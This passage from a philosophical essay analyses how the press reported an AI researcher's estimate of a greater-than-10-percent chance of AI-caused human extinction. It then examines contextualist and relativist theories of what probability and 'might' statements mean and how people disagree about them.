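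Most outlets kept some sign that the figure was one man's opinion. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* has "personally believes", Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) has "in his view", and Fortune (2026) has "He estimates". A CBS News summary (2026) drops his hedge and has him saying that "there's more than a 10% chance". The BBC's report circulated in two versions, and the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline carried both. In one, AI is advancing so quickly that "he believes there is" a greater than 10 percent chance, while the other has only "there is". The British radio station Gaydio opened its story with the unattributed claim and named the speaker afterwards. The headline from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*, gives the figure without naming a speaker.

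In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) wrote that researchers had "publicly acknowledged" a non-zero chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years. People can acknowledge only what is true, so a reporter who uses the word vouches for the claim. But the claim had become much weaker, since Ben also thinks the chance is above zero.

Leaving out "I think" changes little if a probability statement without it only expresses the speaker's confidence, since "he says there is" and "he believes there is" then mean nearly the same thing. But if such a statement asserts a probability that is independent of the speaker, CBS credited Hubinger with a stronger claim than he made. Even then, the paraphrase isn't unfair, because people often use "I think" to make that kind of claim cautiously.

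Changes to the forecast period are easier to assess. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" is only about four years away. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the 10 percent for "the next decade" in the article but for "this decade" in the summary above it. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) uses both "within the decade" and "within the next decade". TRT Haber made the opposite change, extending Coxon's period to ten years. Someone can consistently put the chance of extinction above 10 percent by 2036 and far lower by 2030, so the Los Angeles Times summary attributes to Hubinger a forecast he may well reject.

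Some writers also changed the figure or the event. Maxwell's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, omits "more than", and the article's summary adds "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not attached to his figure. The opening of Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* refers to AI "killing humans", without "all", which would be a far less extreme event.

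More often, the press merged Hubinger's two sentences into a 10 percent chance that AI "could" kill everyone. Taken literally, this is weaker than a 10 percent chance that it will. Charlow (2018), in *Grading Modal Judgment*, discusses a similar case from the philosopher Sarah Moss. You have reason to bet at even odds that a president will be impeached if you believe he probably will be, but not if you believe only that he probably might be. Hubinger almost certainly meant the chance that AI will kill everyone, and most readers probably understood the press's "could" that way too.

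Some coverage also misattributed the figure. The Los Angeles Times summary credits it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", but neither Coxon nor Samuel Marks, a third researcher whom Axios quotes, gave a number in those posts. Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) confuses Hubinger with Coxon and calls him a former employee. The title of Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* attributes the statement to the company, though Newport later quotes Hubinger by name. Two Indian outlets avoided this mistake. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* notes that the estimate is Hubinger's own, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* explains that Anthropic has not officially assigned any such probability.

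### The complaint about false authority

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write AI as Normal Technology, object that the public tends to trust a risk with a number on it more than one described in words, because people usually derive probabilities from an established method. But a probability can also be a guess. They write that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence. In their 2026 introduction to the republished essay, they say that p(doom) mainly serves to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification".

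They want policymakers to understand that probabilities of AI catastrophe, unlike almost all the other quantitative forecasts policymakers see, do not come from a validated model. They do not accuse forecasters of meaning to mislead anyone, and they do not expect people who worry about AI to stop quoting probabilities. They also have no general objection to forecasting with numbers, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its panel of AI experts.

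Harford has a similar complaint. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10 percent was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made experts' forecasts accountable by tying them to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford observes that this method is not much use when the forecast is that everyone will die. He is more interested in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people, because we can observe whether they happen and may learn something from them about larger ones. He also suspects that people exchange p(doom) figures as much to avoid serious conversations about AI as to start them.

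Yalcin's work on "may" and "might" suggests why listeners could mistake a credence for a finding. "Cheerios may reduce the risk of heart disease" sounds like the result of research, although "may" only leaves a possibility open. Yalcin proposes that in such conversations we try to keep our assumptions in line with what the relevant experts know, so we take the sentence as information about their knowledge. Readers could take a headline that gives a "top safety researcher" and a bare 10 percent the same way, but no research comparable to the Cheerios studies supports that figure. The September coverage shows that some journalists dropped the wording that marked the figure as an opinion, but not how readers understood the result.

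Narayanan and Kapoor object to the effect these figures have on listeners. They do not accuse the people who give the figures of dishonesty, so it is not enough to reply that those people don't claim to have measured anything. Hubinger did write "I personally think", and Hinton, whom Scribner reports as putting the risk at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". But such disclaimers do little good if listeners hear the figure without them.

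A better reply is that a stated credence is informative even when no method lies behind it. "AI could kill all humans" does not distinguish Hubinger from Ben, whereas "more than 10 percent" does. His credence may also be evidence about AI, since he works at a leading company and, as Axios points out about such insiders, sees models that the public has not. How strong this evidence is depends on how likely he would be to give the same figure if there were no danger. Suppose Ben thinks that someone in Hubinger's job would give a figure above 10 percent with probability 0.9 if AI is going to cause extinction, and with probability 0.6 if it is not, because worried people tend to choose such jobs. Ben's own credence of 0.01 should then become

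(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 percent. If he replaced the 0.6 with 0.1, it would rise to about 8 percent. Hubinger's figure is therefore worth something to Ben, but to know how much he needs to know how well such figures track the danger, and nobody has a record of past cases from which to work that out.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this, since they allow that forecasts of AI risk may help companies and other private decision-makers. They compare such forecasts to odds on the Kentucky Derby, which people can offer without giving a reason and others can accept or decline. A government that restricts people's actions because of a forecast has to be able to explain the forecast to them, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster. According to Gaydio, the former British minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for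 a new multinational treaty on AI. Hubinger could give his personal view without a full argument, but by this standard a government that acted on Jones's letter would need one.

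## Contextualism: whose information fixes the probability

Someone who says "It's raining" seldom names the place, because her listeners can tell which place she means. Contextualists think that "There is a 20 percent chance of extinction" also leaves something to the situation, namely the information on which the chance is 20 percent. Their truth clause for a bare probability statement is:

"There is an n percent chance that S", used in context c, is true if and only if P(S) = n/100, where P is the probability measure of the information state that c determines.

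On this view, Ana states an ordinary proposition about a body of information. If her context picks out the research published by the day she speaks, her statement is true when that research makes extinction 20 percent probable. She need not mention the research, and in another conversation the same words could be about what the staff of one company know.

Philosophers have developed contextualism mainly for "might", which needs no numbers. On this view, "It might be that S" is true in a context if S holds in at least one possibility that the selected information leaves open. Most, but not all, of the arguments also apply to numerical probabilities.

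### How the context selects the information

The linguist Angelika Kratzer gave the account that most contextualists start from. On her account, "might" and "must" each have a single, fixed meaning, and a phrase such as "given what Holmes knows" tells the listener which possibilities are in question. Without such a phrase, context determines the possibilities. *A Flexible Contextualist Account of Epistemic Modals* (Dowell 2011) quotes Kratzer's example of two people watching a man approach. The one further away sees only an outline and says that it might be Fred, while the nearer one says that it cannot be Fred. Kratzer holds that both speak truly, because each is talking about what they can see from where they stand.

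Ian Hacking argued in 1967 that what people know is sometimes not enough to settle whether a statement about what may be the case is true. In his example, the mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and says that a wreck may be in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a more careful look at the log would show that the wrecked ship went down at least 30 miles further south. Hacking thinks the mate said something false, so on his view the truth of such a statement also depends on what a practicable investigation would reveal.

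Keith DeRose's proposal is more flexible. Context determines both the relevant community, which may be the speaker alone, and the relevant ways of finding things out. This fits a case in which John has had a test that can rule out cancer. Jane, who hasn't seen the results, says that she doesn't know whether John might have cancer and that only the doctors know. Her own information obviously leaves cancer open, so she must be talking about information that includes the doctors'. A forecaster can likewise say that she doesn't know how likely extinction is but that people who have tested the unreleased models may know.

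Counting the results of possible investigations as relevant information causes particular trouble for probability statements. MacFarlane (2008), in *Epistemic Modals Are Assessment-Sensitive*, takes an example from the philosopher Huw Price. A surgeon says that an operation has probably been successful, and that tests could settle the matter but are too painful and expensive to be worth doing. If "probably" took into account whatever the tests would show, the surgeon could not responsibly say it. Forecasters of AI risk are in a similar position, because they give figures while expecting further research to change them.

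### The dilemma of private and pooled information

If each forecaster is speaking of their own information, both speak truly, like Kratzer's two observers, and Ben's "No" contradicts nothing that Ana said.

Now suppose that both forecasters are talking about the probability given their combined evidence, and that this evidence supports 8 percent. Then both their claims are false. Neither was in a position to assert any figure, since neither had heard the other's evidence, and they could not have guessed the answer by averaging their figures. MacFarlane describes a murder case from the philosopher Paul Teller in which one detective knows that the victim's nephew was ten miles from the scene all evening, and another knows that the murder took place between 7 and 8 p.m. Each may reasonably think it fairly likely that the nephew did it, but their combined evidence rules him out.

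The argument against contextualism has five premises:

1. Ana's statement is true only if the information that her context selects gives extinction a probability of 20 percent.
2. That information is either Ana's own or a larger body that includes Ben's.
3. If it is Ana's own, Ben's evidence has no bearing on whether she spoke truly, and his "No" does not contradict her.
4. If it includes Ben's, she needs good reason to think that their combined evidence supports 20 percent, and before hearing him she has none.
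5. Ben's "No" does contradict what Ana said, and she was entitled to say it before she heard from him.

These cannot all be true. The fifth only describes how the exchange seems to us, so a contextualist could dismiss it as an illusion. Most prefer to reject a different claim, though they differ on which one.

### The Boston case

MacFarlane's best-known example illustrates the same difficulty. *New Age Relativism and Epistemic Possibility* (Wright 2007) discusses a version in which Sue says that Bill could be in Boston. Ted replies that he has just seen Bill board a flight to Houston, and Sue says, "Oh. Then I was wrong." If she had been talking about her own information, she would have had nothing to take back, because Bill's being in Boston was compatible with everything she knew when she spoke.

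Perhaps Sue meant what she and Ted knew between them. Wright therefore adds an FBI agent, June, who is listening to the conversation through a hidden device. Sue doesn't know June exists. June also saw Bill board the flight, and thinks to herself that Sue is wrong. MacFarlane points out that it would make no difference if June listened to a recording a year later. To make June's judgement correct, the contextualist has to include what June knows in the information Sue's remark depends on, and then what anyone who ever considers the remark will know.

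At that point hardly anyone could responsibly use the word "might". Wright observes that if "might" meant that nobody knows or could find out otherwise, he could not say that there might be an even number of words in his paper, because anyone could count them. MacFarlane argues that no choice of group works for the contextualist, because the way people respond to such claims pushes her to widen the group, while the ease with which people make them pushes her to narrow it.

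One possible reply is that Ted and June reject only the claim that Bill is in Boston. People do sometimes reject just part of what they are told. If someone tells you it's rumoured that you are leaving California, you can answer "That's completely false" without denying that there is a rumour. But that person would not then say "I was wrong", as Sue does. The reply is even less promising for figures. When Ben answers Ana "No, it is 1 percent", he is plainly rejecting her number. He can't be denying that extinction will happen, because he leaves that open.

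A contextualist might also say that speakers like Sue and June are confused about their own language, and treat "could be in Boston" as if it had the same content in every context. MacFarlane asks why people do not make this mistake with "tall", whose standard also varies with context. Someone who calls Joe tall because he is the tallest graduate student in his department would not take it back after hearing that nearly every professional basketball player is taller.

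Wright doubts that the evidence is as clear as MacFarlane thinks. He finds it natural for Sue to say that Bill can't be in Boston but could have been when she spoke. He also describes a man who goes to cut logs with a chainsaw, wearing shorts and sandals, after Sue warns him that he could get horribly injured. When he comes back unhurt, she doesn't say she was wrong, but calls him a fool and says he could have been badly hurt.

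The chainsaw case is not conclusive, because Sue may be talking about how dangerous chainsaws are rather than about anyone's information. But Ana's statement is at least as similar to Sue's warning as to the remark about Bill. If humanity is still here in 2101, few people would expect Ana to say that there was never a 20 percent chance, just as few blame a forecaster who gave a 20 percent chance of rain when the day stays dry. Retraction is therefore weaker evidence against contextualism about figures than against contextualism about "might". Ben's "No" is still as much of a problem for contextualism, because he says it long before anyone knows the outcome.

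### Several readings at once

In *'Might' Made Right* (2011), Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies reject the assumption that the context must select one body of information. Suppose Alex is helping Billy look for her keys and says they might be in the car. On their account, Alex has put several propositions into play, namely that the keys' being in the car is compatible with what Alex knows, with what Billy knows, and with what they know together. MacFarlane calls this "cloudy" contextualism, after the cloud of propositions around each utterance.

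A speaker may say the sentence if she is in a position to assert at least one proposition in the cloud. A hearer may reject it if, of the propositions he reasonably has an opinion about, he thinks the strongest is false. Alex was entitled to say that the keys might be in the car, because her own information doesn't rule that out. Billy, who remembers having the keys in the house, can say no, because their joint information does rule it out. Alex can then take back her suggestion, or she can insist that she said only that the keys might be in the car. In an earlier paper, *CIA Leaks*, von Fintel and Gillies had used a dialogue in which a speaker gives the second kind of reply as evidence that people need not retract.

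MacFarlane (2010), in *Relativism vs. Cloudy Contextualism*, agrees that these rules fit the original example but thinks they have absurd results elsewhere. In his example, Mordecai and Pascal are playing Mastermind, and Pascal has to guess a row of colours that Mordecai has hidden. Pascal asks whether there might be two reds. Mordecai knows that there are not, but answers that there might be. The first rule permits this answer, because Pascal's information leaves two reds open. But the strongest proposition in play is about what the two know together, and Mordecai knows it to be false. The second rule therefore allows him to reject his own statement as soon as he has made it.

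The obvious repair is to hold speakers to the same standard as hearers. Mordecai could then give his answer only if the cloud contained just the proposition about Pascal's information. MacFarlane finds that plausible, but the example would then be no evidence for clouds. He also objects that the second rule is tailored to "might". "Must" claims become stronger as the group gets smaller, because one member's knowledge may not rule out everything the group's knowledge does. If the rule applied to "must", a listener could reject a well-informed speaker's claim merely because someone else in the group was ignorant.

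The rule is also harder to apply to figures. If Alex and Billy's joint information leaves the car open as a possibility, so does Alex's alone, which is why the joint reading counts as stronger. But "our joint information gives extinction 20 percent" neither follows from "my information gives it 20 percent" nor implies it. None of the propositions in Ana's cloud is the strongest, so the rule does not settle whether Ben may say no. Replacing "strongest" with "based on the most information" would make his "no" legitimate if his own evidence is the most he can judge by.

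Even with that change, it would be hard to say whether Ana was right. The proposition in her cloud about her own information is true, and the others are false. Sackris (2014), who thinks the account unworkable, points out in *It Might Not Be All That Cloudy* that there is no single proposition the speaker can be said to have asserted. The rules can make both Ana's statement and Ben's rejection of it legitimate, but they do not identify anything that one of them is mistaken about.

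### What the speaker meant

Dowell keeps the older assumption that an utterance normally expresses one proposition. In her view, the speaker's intention determines whose information counts, provided that a reasonable listener could work out roughly what that intention is. She calls this condition the Publicity Constraint. The speaker may have in mind her own information, a group's, or even someone else's.

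She answers the dilemma by arguing that people often have good reason to speak for a group. If Alex knows that Billy asks for help as soon as she loses something, Alex has reason to think that Billy has not yet ruled out the car. Alex can then responsibly make a claim about their joint information, and take it back on learning that it was false. If Alex has instead just seen Billy come out of the garage, and knows that Billy searches carefully, the suggestion sounds unwarranted on any reading.

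In the hard case, Alex knows nothing about where Billy has looked. Dowell reports that of roughly 150 people who had read or heard her drafts, mostly philosophers, most thought Alex was not warranted in saying that the keys might be in the car. They thought it better for Alex to ask whether the keys could be there. The poll was informal, and the respondents had just heard Dowell's distinction between using words correctly and having good grounds for a claim, but it does show that the intuition behind the dilemma is less universal than her opponents had supposed.

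Dowell also discusses a probability claim, in a case Sarah Moss suggested to her. A villain says that James Bond is more likely in Zurich than in Paris. Bond's colleague Leiter, who is eavesdropping, says that this is false and that Bond is more likely in Paris. The villain may mean that Zurich is more likely given what he and his boss know, or given what everyone now working on the question knows. Leiter may also misunderstand which of these he means. Dowell thinks listeners disagree about whether Leiter's reply is acceptable because nothing in the situation shows which reading is correct. The reading is clear when the villains' boss says that Bond might be in Zurich, so they will send their henchmen there. The boss can act only on information he has, and it would be odd for Leiter to call his statement false.

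On this account, Ana could mean the probability given the evidence of everyone now studying the question. She would be entitled to her figure if she had good reason to believe she had seen the important evidence, and Ben could show she was wrong by producing evidence she had missed. Contextualism can therefore allow that the two really disagree and that one of them is mistaken.

But the account is hard to apply to forecasters. Ana knows that staff at AI companies work with models the public has not seen, so she has good reason to doubt that her evidence matches everyone's. If she therefore means only her own evidence, Ben has misunderstood her and they have no dispute. Dowell accepts such misunderstandings when speaker and listener know little about each other. They would have to be very common with p(doom), because people quote one another's figures in print without ever meeting. A misunderstanding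 should also be easy to clear up. If Ana explains that she meant only her own evidence, Ben may well answer that he understood that and still thinks 20 percent is far too high.

### Negotiating over the information

Other contextualists think the conflict lies in what Ana and Ben are doing with their sentences. Alex Silk's *Discourse Contextualism* (2016) keeps a contextualist truth clause but does not assume that the context is settled before anyone speaks. People use conversation partly to coordinate their assumptions about the context. When Ana gives her figure, she takes for granted a body of information on which it is right, and so invites Ben to do the same. Ben refuses the invitation by saying "No". Ana can make the invitation without knowing beforehand what Ben will accept.

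Some arguments about AI risk are negotiations over which information to use. Ana may want to rely on surveys of AI researchers, while Ben wants to give more weight to the record of superforecasters. But people can settle a negotiation for convenience, which need not resolve their disagreement. Suppose that Ana and Ben are writing a contingency plan together and agree to leave out all surveys and work with 10 percent. Each would still think the other wrong about extinction. Negotiation also explains little about why June thinks Sue is wrong, since June has no part in Sue's conversation and nothing to propose to her.

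*Asserting Epistemic Modals* (Rudin 2022) makes precise the idea that speakers make proposals. It starts from Robert Stalnaker's standard theory, in which a conversation has a common ground, the propositions that everyone in it publicly takes for granted, and an assertion is a proposal to add another. If "Paul might have been at the party" is about the speaker's own knowledge, then asserting it would be a proposal to add a fact about what she knows. Answering "No" would then mean that she did know Paul wasn't there, which is not what people mean by it.

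Rudin keeps the private truth clause and changes the theory of assertion. In the new theory, a speaker presents her own information as having a certain property and proposes that the shared information come to have it too. Someone who says that Paul might have been at the party presents her information as leaving this open, and proposes that the group leave it open too. A listener who knows that Paul was in Barbados can reject the proposal. For ordinary statements about the world, the theory gives the same results as Stalnaker's.

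Rudin writes about "might", but one can extend the proposal to figures. Ana shows that extinction is 20 percent likely on her information, and proposes that it should also be 20 percent likely on the information she shares with Ben. Her own evidence entitles her to propose this, but Ben's evidence gives him reason to reject it. Although both of their sentences are true, their proposals conflict, because extinction cannot be both 20 percent and 1 percent likely on the shared information.

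The drawback is that Ben's "That's false" no longer means that Ana's sentence is false. If he understands her, he can see that her sentence is true by the truth clause, and he is rejecting her proposal that they both accept it. Rudin considers it an advantage that ordinary truth conditions can produce the effects expressivists describe. He also grants that an expressivist could adopt his account of assertion and drop the claim that Ana is describing her own information. If the dispute is entirely about what to accept together, it is less clear what that claim adds.

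### What contextualism allows Ana to get wrong

Ana can be wrong on a contextualist account, because what a body of information supports does not depend on what she thinks it supports. Suppose the context selects her own information, which gives a 50 percent probability to the arrival of superintelligence by 2100 and a 10 percent probability to extinction if it arrives. If AI can cause extinction in no other way, her information supports a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 5 percent. If she says 20 percent, her statement is false, and Ben can show her this without telling her anything new about AI. She could also be wrong because she overlooks part of her information. Dowell discusses a detective, Schmolmes, who concludes from his interview notes that the gardener might be guilty, although the notes rule the gardener out.

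Whether Ana can make such mistakes depends on which probability measure the context supplies. If the measure is her credences, her statement is equivalent to a credence report, and she can be wrong only by misjudging her own mind. To allow for more serious errors, the contextualist has to use the probabilities that the information supports, whatever Ana thinks. That is straightforward if the Uniqueness Thesis is true, because it allows only one rational credence for each body of evidence.

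If the same evidence permits both 20 percent and 1 percent, as permissive Bayesians think it can, the context has to determine whose way of weighing the evidence counts as well as whose evidence counts. Ana and Ben could then know all the same facts, weigh them differently, and both speak truly. In the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and people concerned about AI, the two groups' forecasts stayed far apart after weeks of exchanging evidence. A contextualist can say that at least one group was mistaken only if the context required both to weigh the evidence in the same way.

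## Relativism: truth that depends on who is assessing

Contextualists think the truth of Ana's statement depends on information fixed by the situation in which she speaks, whether that is only her own information or a whole group's. MacFarlane disagrees. When Ben considers whether there is a 20 percent chance of extinction, he goes by what he knows, and so does anyone else who considers it. In *Assessment Sensitivity*, MacFarlane therefore argues that the truth of such a statement depends on the information of whoever is judging it.

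MacFarlane's relativism about truth covers only part of the language. He believes in an objective world that science can investigate, where the age of the earth does not depend on who is asking. He applies his theory to "might", "probably" and "20 percent chance", and to claims about what is tasty, what will happen, and what people know or ought to do.

### Two contexts

The context of use is the situation in which someone utters a sentence, and the context of assessment is the situation from which someone judges whether the sentence is true. Its truth can depend on both. MacFarlane imagines calling a plate of fresh pasta tasty at noon. By three o'clock it has hardened in the sun and is attracting flies, but that doesn't count against the remark, which was about the flavour at noon. But if his tastes have changed since then, he should judge that flavour by his new ones. Likewise, if Ana says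 in 2026 that there is a 20 percent chance of extinction "within the next decade", her context of use makes the decade end in 2036, even for someone who assesses her words in 2050. That person, however, judges the 20 percent figure by the information available in 2050.

MacFarlane works out his theory for "might" and notes that percentages would need a probability measure as well as a set of open possibilities. With that addition, the theory has two steps. The first defines truth relative to an information state:

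"There is an n percent chance that S" is true relative to an information state if and only if that state's probability measure assigns S a probability of n/100.

Contextualists can accept this too. The theories part at the second step, which specifies where the information state comes from:

"There is an n percent chance that S", used in context c1 and assessed from context c2, is true if and only if P(S) = n/100, where P is the probability measure of the information state relevant at c2.

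A contextualist would put c1 at the end instead of c2. The table applies both versions to Ana's statement, "There is a 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100", and assumes that the contextualist uses Ana's information.

| Who assesses the statement | Probability of extinction on the assessor's information | Relativism | Contextualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, as she speaks | 20 percent | True | True |
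| Ben, at the same time | 1 percent | False | True |
| Someone in 2101 who knows that no extinction occurred | 0 percent | False | True |

Assessed from 2101, Ben's 1 percent is also false, as is every other figure above zero. If humanity survives, people can look back and put the probability at 0, but if it dies out, nobody will be left to put it at 100 percent. So no human who knows the outcome will ever find that Ana's figure was too low. This is not evidence of how dangerous AI is, because only survivors can assess the figures in hindsight.

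### Two neighbouring views

A theory can make truth relative to information without making it relative to the assessor. MacFarlane calls this milder view nonindexical contextualism. Suppose someone says at noon, "It is noon." Some philosophers think she expressed a proposition that was true then and is false at three o'clock. At three we can call that proposition false, but she has nothing to take back, because it was true when she spoke. The milder view treats information the same way. Ana's sentence expresses a proposition that mentions nobody's information and is true relative to some information states and false relative to others. Ben, going by his own information, can say that what she said is false. But he must also grant that her assertion was accurate, because its accuracy depends only on the information she had when she spoke.

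The milder view therefore makes better sense of Ben's "No" than ordinary contextualism does, but it does not explain why anyone in Ana's position should say "I was wrong". A relativist can explain this, because in relativism the accuracy of her assertion also varies with the assessor.

Egan, Hawthorne and Weatherson (2005) published an early version of relativism in *Epistemic Modals in Context*, and MacFarlane had reached the view independently. Like him, they hold that the truth of an utterance is relative to the context in which someone evaluates it. But they make the truth of a proposition relative to a person at a time in a possible world, while MacFarlane makes it relative to a world and a separate information state. He separates the two because we sometimes assess statements made in imaginary situations. To do that, we need to combine the imaginary situation with our own information,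 which includes the fact that the situation isn't real. No single person at a time in a world supplies that combination, because people can know only what is true, so what they know never rules out the world they are in.

### What relative truth requires of speakers

The table assigns truth values but doesn't explain what it means for a statement to be true "as assessed from" somewhere. MacFarlane borrows a comparison from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A Martian could learn which positions on a chessboard are wins for White but fail to understand winning, because it might still think that White tries to avoid those positions. Similarly, we understand relative truth only if we know how it affects what people ought to say.

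MacFarlane answers with two rules:

- **Reflexive Truth Rule.** A speaker may assert something only if it is true as used in, and assessed from, the context she is in when she asserts it.
- **Retraction Rule.** A speaker must retract an earlier assertion if it is not true as used in the original context and assessed from the context she is in now.

The first rule explains why Ana is entitled to her figure before she has heard from Ben. Requiring truth from every context of assessment would forbid nearly all statements of probability, while requiring truth from at least one context would permit almost anything. The first rule alone does not distinguish relativism from the milder view, because Ana is both speaker and assessor when she speaks, so the two theories permit her the same figures.

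They differ over retraction, which involves both the context in which the speaker made the assertion and the context in which she reconsiders it. Someone who retracts an assertion no longer has to defend it, and other people may no longer rely on her word for it. She need not have been at fault in making it. Suppose all your evidence suggests that Uncle Jack is coming to lunch, and you say that he is. When Aunt Sally rings to say he has broken his leg, you take it back, though it was reasonable to say.

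Suppose new research lowers Ana's figure from 20 percent to 5 percent next year. According to relativism, she must then retract her earlier assertion, even though she was right to make it. On the milder view, she must give the new figure if asked but need not retract the old one.

The Retraction Rule applies to what Ana has said, not what she has believed. MacFarlane illustrates the difference with two men in a garden who both consider Viola the loveliest woman on earth. One plants flags in the ground to proclaim it, while the other carries a single flag. When both fall for Cynthia, the first has to pull up his flags, but the second only has to repaint his. Ana's credence is like the carried flag, because once it changes, she has no old credence left to withdraw. Her published figures are like the planted flags, because other people can keep quoting them after she changes her mind.

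Taken strictly, the rule would require Ana to retract her earlier claim whenever her figure moved by a tenth of a percentage point. MacFarlane, discussing statements about the future, allows that in practice we may ask only that assertions be close enough to the truth. More seriously, forecasters don't usually talk as the rule requires. A weather forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain on Saturday and raises it to 60 percent a day later just announces the new figure. MacFarlane points out that explicit retractions are rare for any kind of assertion, because a speaker who admits that a claim was inaccurate has in effect withdrawn it. But the weather forecaster may not admit any inaccuracy and may insist that both forecasts were good.

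Relativism also affects how Ana should describe the change. In MacFarlane's view, the past tense doesn't take us back to our earlier information, so she shouldn't say "The chance of extinction was 20 percent last year and is 5 percent now," even though it sounds natural. He considers someone who has learned that Sarah killed Jenkins alone, but who says that an accomplice was still possible yesterday. If we ask when an accomplice became impossible, the only answer is that it happened when we learned certain facts, as if learning them could remove an accomplice from the crime. He thinks the speaker should say that an accomplice had seemed possible. The wording matters for AI risk because a reassuring report can lower Ana's figure without making anybody safer.

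### Assessors who know less

The philosopher Richard Dietz noticed that relativism gives strange results when the assessor knows less than the speaker. In MacFarlane's version, he proves Theorem X and says that it must be true. The next day he can't remember whether he proved it, refuted it or did neither. As far as he now knows, the theorem could be false. If the truth of "must" depends on what the assessor knows, he should conclude that what he said yesterday was false, which is absurd.

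In his 2008 paper, MacFarlane considered pooling the speaker's knowledge with the assessor's, so that forgetting a proof would make no difference. He saw that this would make it hard to repeat a claim. If Ben repeated Ana's sentence, a third person would assess his statement by pooling her information with Ben's, but would assess Ana's statement by pooling it with Ana's. Pooling would also bring back the contextualist's difficulty with combined evidence, because Ben would have to guess what Ana knows before he could tell her "No".

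The book offers a different solution, in which the context of assessment still determines which information counts, but that information need not be the assessor's own. An assessor will generally go by what the speaker knew when evaluating the speaker's assertion, and by what he knows himself when trying to settle the question. This gives the right result for the theorem. But Ben may be doing both when he answers Ana, and her statement would then be true for one purpose and false for the other. This flexibility lets a relativist accommodate almost any verdict that people give, so those verdicts provide less support for relativism.

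### Whether the linguistic evidence is strong enough

The case for relativism depends on people's readiness to take back what they said. In one version of von Fintel and Gillies's example about Billy's lost keys, Alex refuses to take back her claim that the keys might be in the drawer. When Billy finds nothing there and asks irritably why she mentioned it, Alex replies that she said only that the keys might be there, and that they might have been.

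MacFarlane thinks the example conflates two questions, whether Alex spoke responsibly and whether she must now retract. Billy asks the first when he says "Why did you say that?", and Alex has a good answer. If she still insists that her claim was true, MacFarlane suggests that she meant instead that what she knew at the time didn't rule out the keys being in the drawer. People often leave such qualifications out, as when they say "It's 3:10" and mean about ten past three in the afternoon. A relativist can therefore allow for both speakers who retract and speakers who don't, but this means that a refusal to retract can hardly ever count against the theory.

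Von Fintel and Gillies also find it odd to correct a "might" long afterwards. A detective reads in an old transcript that Al Capone said the loot might be in the safe. The detective knows the safe turned out to be empty, but he would hardly remark that Capone was wrong. MacFarlane answers that it would be just as odd to remark that Capone was right, since neither remark would have a point. If the detective were looking for the loot himself, it would be natural to say "He was wrong". A historian in 2101 might likewise leave Ana's figure uncorrected because nothing depends on it any more.

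One of Hacking's examples is harder to dismiss. A man buys a ticket in a fair lottery and loses. Hacking thinks it would be absurd to say afterwards that his winning had only seemed possible. MacFarlane agrees, but does not think "possible" here refers to anyone's information. Once we know the result, we cannot say "it was possible that he had the winning ticket". MacFarlane is also less willing to say that the man could have won if he supposes that the laws of nature fixed the result in advance, which should make no difference to a claim about what people knew. Survivors in 2101 who say that there was a 20 percent chance of extinction could similarly be talking about how dangerous the situation was. But Ana may be talking about that danger too. If so, her statement is not relative to anyone's information, and relativism is the wrong theory of it.

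Philosophers had proposed similar theories for conditionals, statements about the future and claims to knowledge, and Wright questions more generally whether the kind of linguistic evidence they cite could establish relativism even in principle. One reason for doubt is that less drastic theories may predict the same behaviour. Silk gives examples in which the supposedly distinctive patterns of disagreement arise with ordinary context-sensitive expressions, such as demonstratives ("this", "that") and quantifiers ("every", "some"). Fitts, in *Relevance in Epistemic Modal Disagreement*, attributes the puzzling cases to pragmatics, the study of how people use sentences in conversation. He distinguishes between a speaker having in mind what a person or group knows and having in mind some external source of information, and uses this distinction to explain why some replies sound right and others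 don't.

MacFarlane objects to theorists who rely on evidence about when people make "might" claims but discard evidence about when people reject or retract them. He points out that semanticists usually give more weight to which sentences speakers find incompatible than to which ones they are willing to accept. His objection is fair against anyone who dismisses the evidence of rejection and retraction as confusion, but it doesn't apply to Silk or Fitts, who accept that evidence and explain it differently. It also doesn't establish how often ordinary speakers retract "might" claims, which requires experiments such as those in *Epistemic modals and context*.

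MacFarlane also has an argument that does not depend on intuitions about particular conversations. He asks which rules would serve people best, using claims about who knows what as his example. People who judge every claim by present standards can forget the earlier standards, which they would have to remember if they let old claims stand. This advantage plausibly extends to "might", since nobody needs a record of what Alex knew once Billy has looked in the drawer. But anyone who wants to find out how good a forecaster is has to keep the old figures and know what evidence they were based on.

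### Figures one expects to give up

Suppose Ana knows that a major investigation will report next year. Bad findings would raise her figure to 50 percent and good ones would lower it to 5 percent. If she gives bad findings a probability of one third, her figure today should be

1/3 × 50 + 2/3 × 5 = 20 percent.

She can therefore be certain that 20 percent is the right figure to give now and that she will reject it in a year.

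Schroeder and Ross, in *Reversibility or Disagreement*, call this feature reversibility. They argue that it is incompatible with how invariantists, including relativists, explain disagreement. Invariantists hold that words such as "might" and "probably" contribute the same thing to truth conditions in every context. If Ana knew that next year, after learning more and forgetting nothing, she would reject her present estimate of the age of the earth, she would have good reason to abandon it today. Knowing that she would reject her 20 percent in the same way gives her no reason to abandon it now. Her present and future probabilities therefore do not seem to conflict as two estimates of the earth's age do. But if they don't, it is unclear why Ana's figure and Ben's should, since Ben too is judging from different information.

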